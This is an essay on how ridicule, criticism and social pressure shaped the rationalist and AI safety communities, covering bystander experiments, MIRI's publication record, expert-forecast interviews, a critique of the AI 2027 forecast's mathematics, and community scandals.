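Yudkowsky set out this view in October 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. The smoke was reported by 75 percent of students who were alone, but by only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

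In more than 60 percent of the groups of three, nobody raised the alarm. Students who were alone failed to raise it a quarter of the time, so if each group member had been as ready to act, all three would have failed to do so less than 2 percent of the time (a quarter of a quarter of a quarter).

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to be the one who panics over nothing. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, and they all take the calm as a sign that there is no fire. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but he thinks people walk out when they hear one because it makes leaving respectable. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AI. Each new sign of danger would be open to argument, and people who waited for an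 alarm would wait too long.

Yudkowsky thought he had seen social pressure at work among AI researchers. At one conference, most of the famous researchers on a panel agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He stood up and asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's earlier confidence had come from a wish to dampen hype and win applause, not from an actual forecast. That may be right, but we have only his account of the mood in the room. An expert can also have good reasons for thinking something is decades away without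 knowing what the next two years will bring.

The finding that people help less often in groups has held up well. In *Bystander Effect*, Barleben and O’Mahony describe a 1981 review of 56 comparisons, in 48 of which people helped more often when alone. About 75 percent of people helped when alone, against less than 53 percent in groups. But those comparisons are about helping in general, and psychologists are more sure that people hold back than why they do. Yudkowsky gave another reason in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, which is that everyone hopes somebody else will go first.

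Latané and Darley preferred a third explanation, that people who see others relaxed conclude the smoke is harmless. Students who stayed in the room reportedly said they hadn't believed it was smoke. If the same is true of AI, most of the people who kept quiet weren't hiding a worry. Ridicule would then have kept them quiet by making the danger seem unreal, and a promise not to laugh at anyone would have helped little.

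### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021), a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future of their field, answered Yudkowsky in the essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepted that people are less cautious when they are ashamed of seeming afraid, but she doubted that they are waiting for an alarm or that an alarm would solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors didn't leave even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had hoped to finish their meals.

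In Grace's experience, concern usually builds in steps. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, somebody else sniffs the air, and a third person gets up to look. Each takes a small risk of looking silly and makes it easier for the next person to do the same. She thinks public concern about the ozone layer and climate change grew similarly, with no single moment when worrying became respectable. In the 1970s a few biologists became uneasy about experiments that combined DNA from different species. Other scientists opposed them until the end, but the biologists still got their conference on the risks, at Asilomar in California.

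If Yudkowsky is right, people should act now, since they will never feel less embarrassed than they do today. If Grace is right, ridicule slows people down without stopping them, and there are ways to speed them up, such as giving them evidence they can point to instead of relying on their own nerve. It is easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary. She also pointed out that fire alarms are things people build, and suggested that an endorsement from someone like Stephen Hawking came closer to being an alarm than any technical breakthrough.

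In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. In introducing it, the center said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that it hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts had such concerns. This is close to what Yudkowsky says a fire alarm does. The organizers evidently believed that something was keeping experts quiet.

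Something other than embarrassment may have kept people quiet. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the first people to sign, had left Google that month so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The technology had also changed. MIRI (2024) credited ChatGPT and other developments with shifting the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express in politics without seeming extreme. Over several months, people became more willing to talk, partly because they had better evidence and partly because somebody famous had gone first. This fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's.

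### Watching someone else get laughed at

None of the people in the smoke experiment faced ridicule, though some may have feared it. The psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson addressed the question more directly in two experiments, published in 2000 as "Jeer Pressure". Their later paper, *Is It You or Is It Me?*, describes both experiments and a third.

In the first experiment, people watched eight minutes of stand-up comedy on video. One group saw the comedian make fun of another man, who had tried to join a lonely hearts club and been told that its members weren't that desperate. A second group saw him tell the same jokes about himself, and a third heard jokes with no target. Everyone then rated some cartoons on a sheet that already showed ratings supposedly from earlier participants. These ratings were fake, with the lowest scores for the funniest cartoons. People who had watched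 the comedian mock somebody else followed the fake ratings more closely than people in the other two groups.

When Janes and Olson asked them to throw rings over a peg, they were also more likely to stand either very close, where it is hard to miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing. Psychologists treat both choices as signs that a person is afraid to fail.

The second experiment used a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre, in which either the instructor or his assistant made fun of the instructor's mistakes. The results were the same. People who had heard the assistant's jokes were also quicker to recognize words such as "humiliated" and "mocked" on a screen, so rejection was apparently on their minds. This accounted for their fear of failure but not for their conformity. Janes and Olson suggest that they may have conformed because they didn't want to stand out.

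The experiments show that ridicule can affect people who are not its target and have no reason to think they will be, since none of the participants were ever going to meet the comedian. At most, this supports Yudkowsky's side by suggesting that a graduate student who hears colleagues laughing at him might become more careful about the subject of AI without being laughed at. Janes and Olson measured the effect within minutes, on matters as trivial as how funny a cartoon was. They did not test whether people will hide a belief they already hold about something important, or for how long. Watching someone else's humiliation also didn't make people less creative, so these experiments don't support the idea that mockery stops people from having unusual thoughts.

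The pressure can also work in either direction, because people in the experiments moved towards whatever they thought others had said. Someone would learn to keep quiet about extinction if they worked among sceptics, or about their doubts if they lived with rationalists who laughed at sceptics.

### Weirdness points

In 2014 Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, wrote that "people take weird opinions less seriously" and proposed that each person has a limited number of "weirdness points" to spend. He advised others in the movement who wanted to promote one strange idea to be ordinary in other ways, dress well, and not bring up cryonics at the same time. He also suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and not talk about it much on sites such as 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers site.

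So at least one person publicly advised others to say less about AI because it sounded strange. Someone gave similar advice in *How nervous should we be about talking about/recommending action on AI risk?*, a thread from a question-and-answer session with the science writer Tom Chivers. This person "really likes MIRI" but would leave it out of anybody's first introduction to effective altruism, because newcomers already have to accept the strange idea that they shouldn't give their money to cancer research.

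Both were talking about tactics, and neither wanted anyone to give up the subject for good. Hurford also warned that his evidence wasn't very strong. By contrast, 80,000 Hours eventually put AI at the top of its list of the world's problems.

The idea of weirdness points hurt some people. One effective altruist had always been afraid that others would dislike them for being odd, but took comfort in thinking that this didn't matter to their goals. After reading about the idea, they felt that every odd thing they did made the world worse. The advice is hardest on people who seem odd for reasons they can't help, since they start with fewer points than everyone else.

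The number of points may not be fixed, either. Social psychologists had long held a similar theory of "idiosyncrasy credits", in which people earn the right to be unusual by being useful to a group. In her blog post *The economy of weirdness*, Grace made fun of the budget by imagining an activist who wears the right suit and follows the right sports to save up for one speech "in favor of invertebrate equality".

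### Honour and bluntness

In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization close to MIRI, objects to managing impressions at all. She describes public relations as guessing what might upset people and trying to avoid it. She argues that because there is no limit to what might upset somebody, the habit "tends to pull a person away from communicating anything at all". She recommends defending one's honour instead, by which she means keeping to a known standard, such as always paying one's debts.

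A reader with a diploma in public relations replied that the profession already defines its job as looking after reputation, which includes "what you do". Another reader pointed out that honour works only in front of people who care about it and judge fairly, while public relations is for dealing with someone who wants to twist your words. This is a good objection in the case of SneerClub, whose users don't promise to be fair, but Salamon's advice doesn't depend on winning them over and gives people a reason to stop trying.

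In a comment on the EA Forum, Salamon wrote that she wanted to belong to a community where people "say what they think is true", but that the discussion she was replying to made her feel she should "cower in fear and try to avoid social attack".

At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. In May its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, explained its approach. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, to "hoard status and credibility points" and to spend none of them on being weird. MIRI rejected this advice, and Duleba wrote that "we are simply telling the truth as we know it."

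She gave three reasons. Plenty of other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach. Audiences could tell when somebody was manipulating them. And MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it didn't believe a diluted message could achieve that. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI to things.

Duleba also wrote that many people at the more diplomatic organizations agreed with MIRI in private and said something weaker in public. If so, many were still censoring themselves in 2024, a year after hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction. She had direct contact with these people, but also had an interest in believing that they secretly agreed with her. Her critics had presented their advice to her as political strategy, so even people who did agree may have held back because they thought moderation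 would get better laws, rather than because they feared ridicule.

MIRI's bluntness made it easier to criticize, which is one advantage of being blunt. On LessWrong, a reader of MIRI's announcement praised its honesty and then replied "in that same spirit" that Yudkowsky had no good record of predicting how AI would progress. Another user defended him by saying that we can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. That defence is reasonable, but the experts on Yudkowsky's panel could have used it too.

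### "Phyg"

Critics have often called LessWrong a cult. Yudkowsky himself wrote about the risk of cultishness in December 2007, more than two years before RationalWiki had an article about the site. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", he argued that any group with a shared purpose will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep resisting it. In "Cultish Countercultishness", he warned that people can be so nervous about joining a cult that they become afraid to agree with one another. The timing suggests that the rationalists didn't need organized mockery to start examining themselves.

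Fear of looking ridiculous changed how people spelled things more than it kept them quiet. By 2012 some LessWrong users were writing "phyg" instead of "cult" so that search engines wouldn't connect the word with the site. "Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. One user called a post "Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough".

The early essays did not prevent trouble. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account of the secrecy and psychological pressure she had experienced around the institute, and of her psychotic episode. The post drew hundreds of comments, in which people who had been there confirmed some parts and disputed others. Taylor wrote it after reading a similar account by a former employee of Leverage Research, another group with links to the rationalists. These accounts were more useful than the general warnings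 of 2007 or the jokes about cults, because former insiders could give dates and describe what had happened to them.

Scott Alexander gave the best-known answer to outside critics in "Yes, We Have Noticed the Skulls" (2017). He compared them to people who tell economists that human beings aren't perfectly rational, as if no economist had ever thought of it. He argued that rationalists had been discussing their own typical mistakes for years, and that critics should at least start from those discussions. This is a fair reply to lazy criticism. But people can know about a mistake and still make it, and a community that has already written about its faults may find it too easy to answer a complaint with a link.

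In 2022, effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their own movement. It drew more than 300 entries and gave out about $120,000 in prizes. Alexander doubted how much they wanted such criticism. He argued that people in a movement can enjoy sweeping attacks on the whole of it, because no particular person has to do anything about them, and that it hurts more to hear that one named organization got one thing wrong. The contest did reward specific criticism, including detailed checks of the movement's calculations. People who mock the movement rarely offer this kind of criticism, because it is hard to make a calculation error funny.

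Members of the community also made fun of themselves. By 2009, LessWrong users were trading "Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts", modelled on jokes about the actor Chuck Norris being invincible. Alexander writes a series of stories about unbearable parties in the San Francisco area where the guests talk a lot like his readers. One effective altruist recommended a parody that portrayed the movement as terrible by exaggerating all its faults, saying the parody made points an essay couldn't.

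There is a little evidence that seeing someone laugh at himself is good for people. In their third experiment, Janes and Olson showed people a lesson on haiku by a professor who made gentle jokes about himself, about somebody else, or not at all. Those who saw him joke about himself respected him more and did better on a creativity test afterwards. The self-mockery in the first two experiments did not have these effects, perhaps because it was harsher or because Janes and Olson used a different creativity test.

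### When the critics knew where he worked

In February 2019 Alexander asked the moderators of the Reddit forum for his blog to close its weekly "culture war" thread, where people argued about race, gender and politics. He said critics had picked out the worst comments from the thread and treated them as his opinions. Some had published his real name, which he was trying to keep from his psychiatric patients. Others had written to his friends telling them to drop him, and one had posed as a patient and called the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. The regulars continued the discussion without him on a new forum.

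This is the clearest case of a well-known rationalist changing what he would host because of hostile outsiders, and Alexander himself gave that as the reason. But he was describing harassment, and he feared losing his job, which is more than a fear of looking ridiculous. The thread also wasn't about AI, and Alexander has kept writing about AI risk for a large audience.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was also ridiculed over something other than AI. In December 2014 he wrote in a comment on his popular blog that as a young man he had been so terrified of making women uncomfortable that he begged a psychiatrist for drugs to remove his sex drive. He was trying to explain why shy, bookish men don't feel privileged. Some feminist writers replied with sympathy, but others mocked him, and strangers were still bringing up the comment years later.

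Aaronson kept blogging, but in October 2017, the same month as Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms, he published a case for keeping quiet. In "The Kolmogorov Option" he praised Andrei Kolmogorov, a great mathematician who built a small world where people could do honest mathematics instead of challenging Stalin's government. Aaronson thought that someone with an opinion that could ruin them might do well to do the same and wait. Alexander replied that keeping quiet also does harm. He argued that if a society forbids people to question even one trivial falsehood, its most curious and honest members will keep running into it, and the society will end up punishing the people it needs most.

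Aaronson's history with AI safety suggests another reason for silence. He had known Yudkowsky's arguments since about 2006 and was willing to say embarrassing things in public, but he did not work on the problem until 2022, when he took leave from his university to join OpenAI. In a lecture that autumn, he said he had never thought the worry was absurd, but had stayed away because a science needs either experiments or precise mathematics to reveal its mistakes, and for a long time he couldn't see how AI safety would get either.

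## Where did hostile critics find real weaknesses?

Aaronson had stayed away from AI safety because he couldn't see how the field would discover its own mistakes. Several outsiders shared this worry, and some of them went looking for the mistakes. A few were rude about what they found, but others raised the same faults politely, so we can ask what the rudeness added.

### MIRI's missing papers

In 2014 a Tumblr user called su3su2u1 complained that almost every effective altruist they knew gave money to MIRI. The writer, who claimed to have a physics doctorate and to work in machine learning, called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization" and compared donating to it with paying for one's own entertainment.

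Scott Alexander, who had once done odd jobs for MIRI, defended it and published the resulting argument on Slate Star Codex as *Tumblr on MIRI*. He thought the remark about fan fiction was partly a mean-spirited potshot, since what MIRI's employees write in their spare time is their own business. But when he listed MIRI's achievements, su3su2u1 replied with figures.

By the physicist's count, MIRI had produced six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in its history. Most people who finish a physics doctorate publish that many on their own, in about half the time. Hardly anyone cited MIRI's papers except Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which MIRI cited in return. The physicist, who had left physics after graduate school, claimed to have one paper with more citations than everything MIRI had published in peer-reviewed journals. MIRI's most promising recent work was a set of results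 in mathematical logic, but these were still unreviewed drafts on its website.

Alexander and two allies, one of whom worked at MIRI, gave several answers. MIRI had existed largely to spread an idea, and by 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were repeating it. It had turned to mathematics only the year before, and no journal existed for the strategic questions it had worked on until then. It was short of people who could turn results into papers, and Yudkowsky was slow at formal writing. Some of MIRI's supporters thought academics chase publications at the expense of progress. Alexander partly sympathized, because he was spending weeks on paperwork for a psychiatric study he could have done in two hours.

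The physicist's reply about outreach was the best part of the exchange. If MIRI wanted AI researchers to work on its ideas, citations would show directly whether they were doing so. Praise from a famous cosmologist was at most a step towards getting them to. The physicist also rejected the excuse that MIRI had recently changed direction, having heard its staff describe research as its main purpose well before 2013.

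Alexander reported that by the end everyone more or less agreed MIRI had done badly at publishing, but disagreed about whether it had a good excuse. The criticism was correct about the record, but citations arrive slowly, so a 2014 count was a poor guide to how many researchers would soon take up the subject. A mathematician in the comments gave a better reason to care about formal papers. He wrote that a "surprising and sad number of proofs" fail when the sketch is written up in full. That ought to worry an institute that hopes to prove results about machine safety.

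Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* had made the same complaint two years earlier, without jokes. Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors kept asking him about MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) had already said it was a shame that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI's risks, but it did not think the institute was a good place to give. In 2012 Karnofsky explained why at great length.

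Karnofsky thought the institute's staff published little for their number and seemed more interested in LessWrong posts and rationality training than in research. They had set no clear goals that would show whether they were failing. They believed they were unusually rational, but had few achievements to support that belief. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

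Karnofsky also attacked the institute's main argument, which assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent that works out the best action and takes it. He thought it could just as well be a tool that works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. He considered tools much safer. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if the institute switched on an all-powerful "Friendly" agent, even after a hundred brilliant people had checked the design. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

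The institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. He listed improvements already under way, such as a strategic plan, a donor database and having several people check the bank accounts. One reader remarked that all of this was in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Muehlhauser also admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated how rational they were.

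He and Yudkowsky did not concede the point about tools. They argued that a plan too complicated for people to check is dangerous whoever carries it out, and that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh would have good reason to build an agent. A systems administrator commented that he did something similar at work, letting a program act without asking him once it answered his question reliably. Companies have since done the same with chatbots, which began by answering questions and now carry out tasks, so the institute was right that developers would have reason to build agents. But Karnofsky was right that useful, limited systems would come first and give people something to experiment on.

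In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. This was a year before su3su2u1's post, so the joke can't have caused the change. It came a year after Karnofsky's post, but he doesn't deserve all the credit, since he had noticed that new managers were already fixing things.

He later helped run Open Philanthropy, where he could test his criticism properly. In 2016 it set up a review of five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its technical advisers thought MIRI's approach had limited potential compared with other research. They agreed that the approach was unlikely to help if somebody built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because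 MIRI had described the problem early and might improve. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date, and Open Philanthropy (2017) followed it with $3.75 million over three years.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) put the risks of AI first. He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying but weren't bothering to explain them. He stopped believing this when he got to know the experts.

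The physicist's mockery got Alexander to respond, but the argument became useful when the physicist stopped joking and started counting. MIRI's director answered Karnofsky carefully, but it is hard to say how much Karnofsky's politeness helped, because he was also advising MIRI's donors, and a charity will usually listen to its donors' adviser even if he is rude. Neither critic turned MIRI into an ordinary academic institute. Five years after it chose mathematics over outreach, it decided to keep most of its new research private.

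### Kruel's questions

Karnofsky had guessed at what the experts thought, but Alexander Kruel, a German LessWrong user, had asked them. Kruel had been one of the site's most persistent critics since the basilisk affair of 2010, and in 2011 he began emailing AI researchers a short list of questions. He asked by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine as good as people at science and programming, and how likely such a machine was to wipe out humanity if built badly. He posted the answers on LessWrong.

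AI Impacts, the research group that Grace works for, later counted 37 interviews. Among the people who gave a full set of dates, the median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most of them seemed to find extinction implausible. Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, was an exception and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

These answers ruled out any claim by the institute's admirers that experts shared their fear, or by people who laughed at the whole subject that experts thought human-level AI was centuries away. The interviews are weak as a survey, because Kruel chose whom to write to and heard only from people willing to answer a stranger. But few others had asked, and anyone could read the replies in full.

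Kruel also ran a blog where he attacked MIRI and LessWrong much more harshly. In November 2014 he wrote that the quarrel had become a flame war and was harming his health, and he offered to let his targets attach replies to his posts. His harshness seems to have hurt him more than it hurt MIRI. The neutral questions were his most useful contribution, and researchers still had a use for them after the quarrel ended.

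### The arithmetic of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about companies that automate AI research and risk losing control of the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, led the project, and Scott Alexander helped with the writing. The project also published a mathematical forecast of when AI could replace the best programmers at an AI company.

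That June a pseudonymous physicist called titotal posted a very long critique with the word "bad" in its title. It was sarcastic in places, but titotal had read the code, rerun the calculations and shown the working. Titotal accepted rough models but objected to people treating this one as rigorous research and planning their lives around it.

The main dispute was about "time horizons". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months, or faster by some recent measures. If each doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential.

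The forecasters also used a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and they gave it about as much weight as the ordinary exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.65, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. The time horizon then becomes infinite.

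This makes the starting point matter surprisingly little. Suppose an AI needs a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, to replace a programmer. The table shows how long it would take to reach that horizon if today's models can manage an hour's work, and if they can manage only a second's.

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
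|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 7.4 | 33 months | 24 months |
| One second | 19.2 | 86 months | 39 months |

Making today's AI 3,600 times worse delays the result by more than four years on the ordinary exponential, but by 15 months on the faster curve. So the forecast depends mostly on the 10 percent figure, which the forecasters chose by judgement.

They had reasons to expect some acceleration. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may be easier. And a machine that could do any task would have an infinite horizon, so the infinity isn't absurd in itself. titotal replied that these reasons don't support this particular curve, and that METR had tested so few models that several very different curves fitted the results about equally well.

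The project also had smaller faults. The forecasters had fitted another curve to one benchmark's scores, but titotal reported that the simulation did not use that curve. People from the project had also shared a graph online showing a curve that their model had not produced.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thanked titotal, accepted some of the criticisms and disputed others. At the end of 2025 the project published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than the old one had. The forecasters said this was mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Titotal had also attacked how the old model handled this speed-up. That may have influenced the change, but the forecasters had also had most of a year to think about it.

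The criticism was largely correct. It showed that readers had less reason to believe the forecast date for automated programmers than the pages of supporting analysis suggested. It didn't show that automated programmers were far away in 2025, because a badly built model can still give roughly the right date.

The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and thought the forecasters should have sent their work to a journal. A defender of *AI 2027* found the heading insulting and the advice baffling, since the critique had called the work bad. A reader explained that a journal editor would have sent the model to anonymous referees, who might have found the faults before anyone built a story on them. Without that step, far more people would read *AI 2027* than would read titotal's critique, and most would see the long appendices and assume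 the authors knew what they were doing.

This is a good argument for having forecasts checked before publication, though not necessarily by a journal. A referee might not have run the code, as titotal did, and a forecast about the next two years can't be delayed long for review. The project could have paid a hostile stranger to go through the model before publication. The jokes in titotal's critique did little harm, because readers could ignore them and still check the calculations. Cowen's heading came with no calculations, and it gave the forecast's defenders something easier to argue about.

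### Who warned about misconduct first?

People who mock the rationalists often say they saw the community's scandals coming. Checking this would require dated posts from the mocking forums that gave a particular warning before anyone else did, and nobody seems to have collected them. But some early warnings from other people do have dates.

#### Race science

The March 2021 version of RationalWiki's article *Scott Alexander* complained that he did not always remove racist and sexist comments from his blog, and added that some of his fellow rationalists also objected to this. One objection from the community's edge came in January 2014, two years before SneerClub opened, when a blogger called apophemi explained why they did not want to appear on a list of rationalist blogs. They were tired of people who treated racist and neoreactionary ideas as interesting topics for calm debate.

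In 2020, someone who had worked in effective altruism for years wrote a post asking the movement to distance itself from Alexander's blog for similar reasons. Other members downvoted the post, and one called its account of the affair biased and misleading. Critics inside the community were early and often polite, but other members did not always agree with them.

Émile Torres, a hostile outsider, uncovered the most damaging document, Nick Bostrom's old email to the Extropians mailing list about race and intelligence. Torres had found it by the end of 2022. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the list's archive and published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology. He all but said that the search was his reason, so this is a fairly clear case of a critic forcing a response. Torres didn't need to ridicule the email, because its contents were damaging enough.

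#### Abusive groups

In August 2018 an anonymous member posted on the EA Forum about Leverage Research, one of the groups described in the personal accounts of 2021. The post described how secretive the group was and how little it had published for the money it had raised. This gave readers some specific reasons to be careful, though the post did not describe the psychological harm that a former employee reported three years later.

 

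The worst case is the Zizians, the breakaway group around Ziz LaSota. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes its members as linked to six deaths. A rationalist had put up an anonymous website warning people about the group before the killings of January 2025 made it famous. Outsiders had been calling the whole rationalist community a cult since about 2010, but newcomers couldn't learn which group to avoid from a joke about thousands of people.

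#### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised much of his fortune to effective altruism, including AI safety. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leaders of the movement about his honesty as early as 2018. Because the warnings were private, donors and grant recipients did not hear them.

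A few months before the collapse, the pseudonymous Sven Rone published a warning in an entry to the movement's own criticism contest. Rone argued that a movement so dependent on a cryptocurrency billionaire would find it hard to judge his industry fairly. Rone was right about the conflict of interest but did not accuse the billionaire of stealing.

The mockers can claim some credit over FTX. David Gerard's 2017 book ridiculed cryptocurrency as a business full of fraud, and anyone who shared his contempt would have avoided FTX without knowing anything about Bankman-Fried. Such broad suspicion takes little effort and is sometimes right, but it doesn't help anyone tell a thief from an honest person in the same trade. The bankruptcy, rather than any of the warnings, eventually changed the movement's behaviour.

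Duncan's hostile essay appeared in September 2026, after these events, so it is a history rather than a warning. Duncan collects many of the stories and asks whether the public should trust people from this community on AI. That question is reasonable when the same people want to advise governments or check one another's work, but it has much less bearing on whether their arguments about AI are sound.

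### A field that checks itself

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of AI safety as a culture. They looked at four ways its members meet or produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, so that people absorb moral commitments and factual beliefs together. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company, then notices that the same community has shaped every step.

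The study is serious and doesn't mock anyone, yet when somebody posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, they drew only three comments, mostly about how hard the text was to read. The study doesn't show that the community's beliefs are false, since people can come to a true belief through their friends. Alexander had made a similar defence of MIRI in 2014, pointing out that only three or four teams studied his psychiatric questionnaire and that they naturally cited one another.

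Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a more worrying account because it examines funding as well as citations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. METR began as a project of an organization founded by Paul Christiano, who is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Its reporter found that people generally seemed to handle these ties in good faith, but the ties make it harder for outsiders to trust the results.

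Researchers gave the publication Transformer practical reasons for avoiding journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like "three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, collected less flattering reasons in 2023. Safety researchers told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that nobody wanted to write them. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who skip their conferences keep reinventing old methods.

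Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, helped to develop a mathematical model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's wishes without knowing exactly what they are. He meant it as a language for describing problems, and complains that people from LessWrong kept attacking it as a failed solution. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that it had more than a hundred posts on the idea, and that Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, Stuart Russell, had presented it as a solution. Another researcher, Lawrence Chan, agreed with much of this but recalled Hadfield-Menell explaining his purpose several times in person, and regretted never having written that explanation up. Hadfield-Menell and Habryka both had a point, because LessWrong had given the idea plenty of attention, but the posts didn't help much if most of them misunderstood the paper.

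Ridicule has probably made this separation worse. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger wrote that some established researchers read LessWrong and decide its users are too ignorant to know how ignorant they are. People who expect that reception have little reason to submit a paper, and if they don't submit, academics have less chance to change their own minds about the field.

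In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers for five signs of careful practice, trying to measure whether outsiders check the field's claims. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

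Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie coded them all himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. His 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of independent verification is 0 to 27.8 percent. He calls the results indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

Another weakness of the measure is that a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result, because other people usually replicate a result only after it appears. Most papers in most sciences would probably fail the same test, and Navaie's pilot has no comparison group from the rest of AI research. It would be better to look at older papers and find out whether anyone has checked them since.

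Still, Navaie's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the exact figure. He wants researchers who make a major claim about safety to commission at least one "hostile replication", in which outsiders assume the result is wrong and try to show that it is. titotal did much the same for *AI 2027* without being asked, two months after it came out.

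## Where did the mockery turn out to be wrong?

People who mock AI safety seldom state a claim outright in a joke, but many have also made claims that others can check, in dated essays and interviews. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test four things they had said or implied: that AI would not get much more capable, that only machines in science fiction act against their operators' wishes, that companies' warnings are advertising, and that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

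### "Just better and better gadgets"

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. One was how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts down two and adds another. GPT-2's answer, which Alexander reprinted in *My Bet*, was "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" Alexander was willing to bet that bigger models would stop making such mistakes. In June 2022 Marcus agreed that newer models got more answers right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away, in a passage that Alexander quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*.

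Pinker joined the argument that month with an essay that Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker thought "general intelligence" meant nothing, because a strategy is intelligent only for some goal in some setting. He therefore expected no superintelligence and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets". He wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one.

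In February 2023, Pinker discussed ChatGPT in an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). For 25 years he had begun his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI lacked common sense, and he had been "terrified" that ChatGPT would spoil the lecture. It didn't, because when he told it that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., it couldn't say whether she was alive at noon. He called the goal of building AGI "incoherent" and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve."

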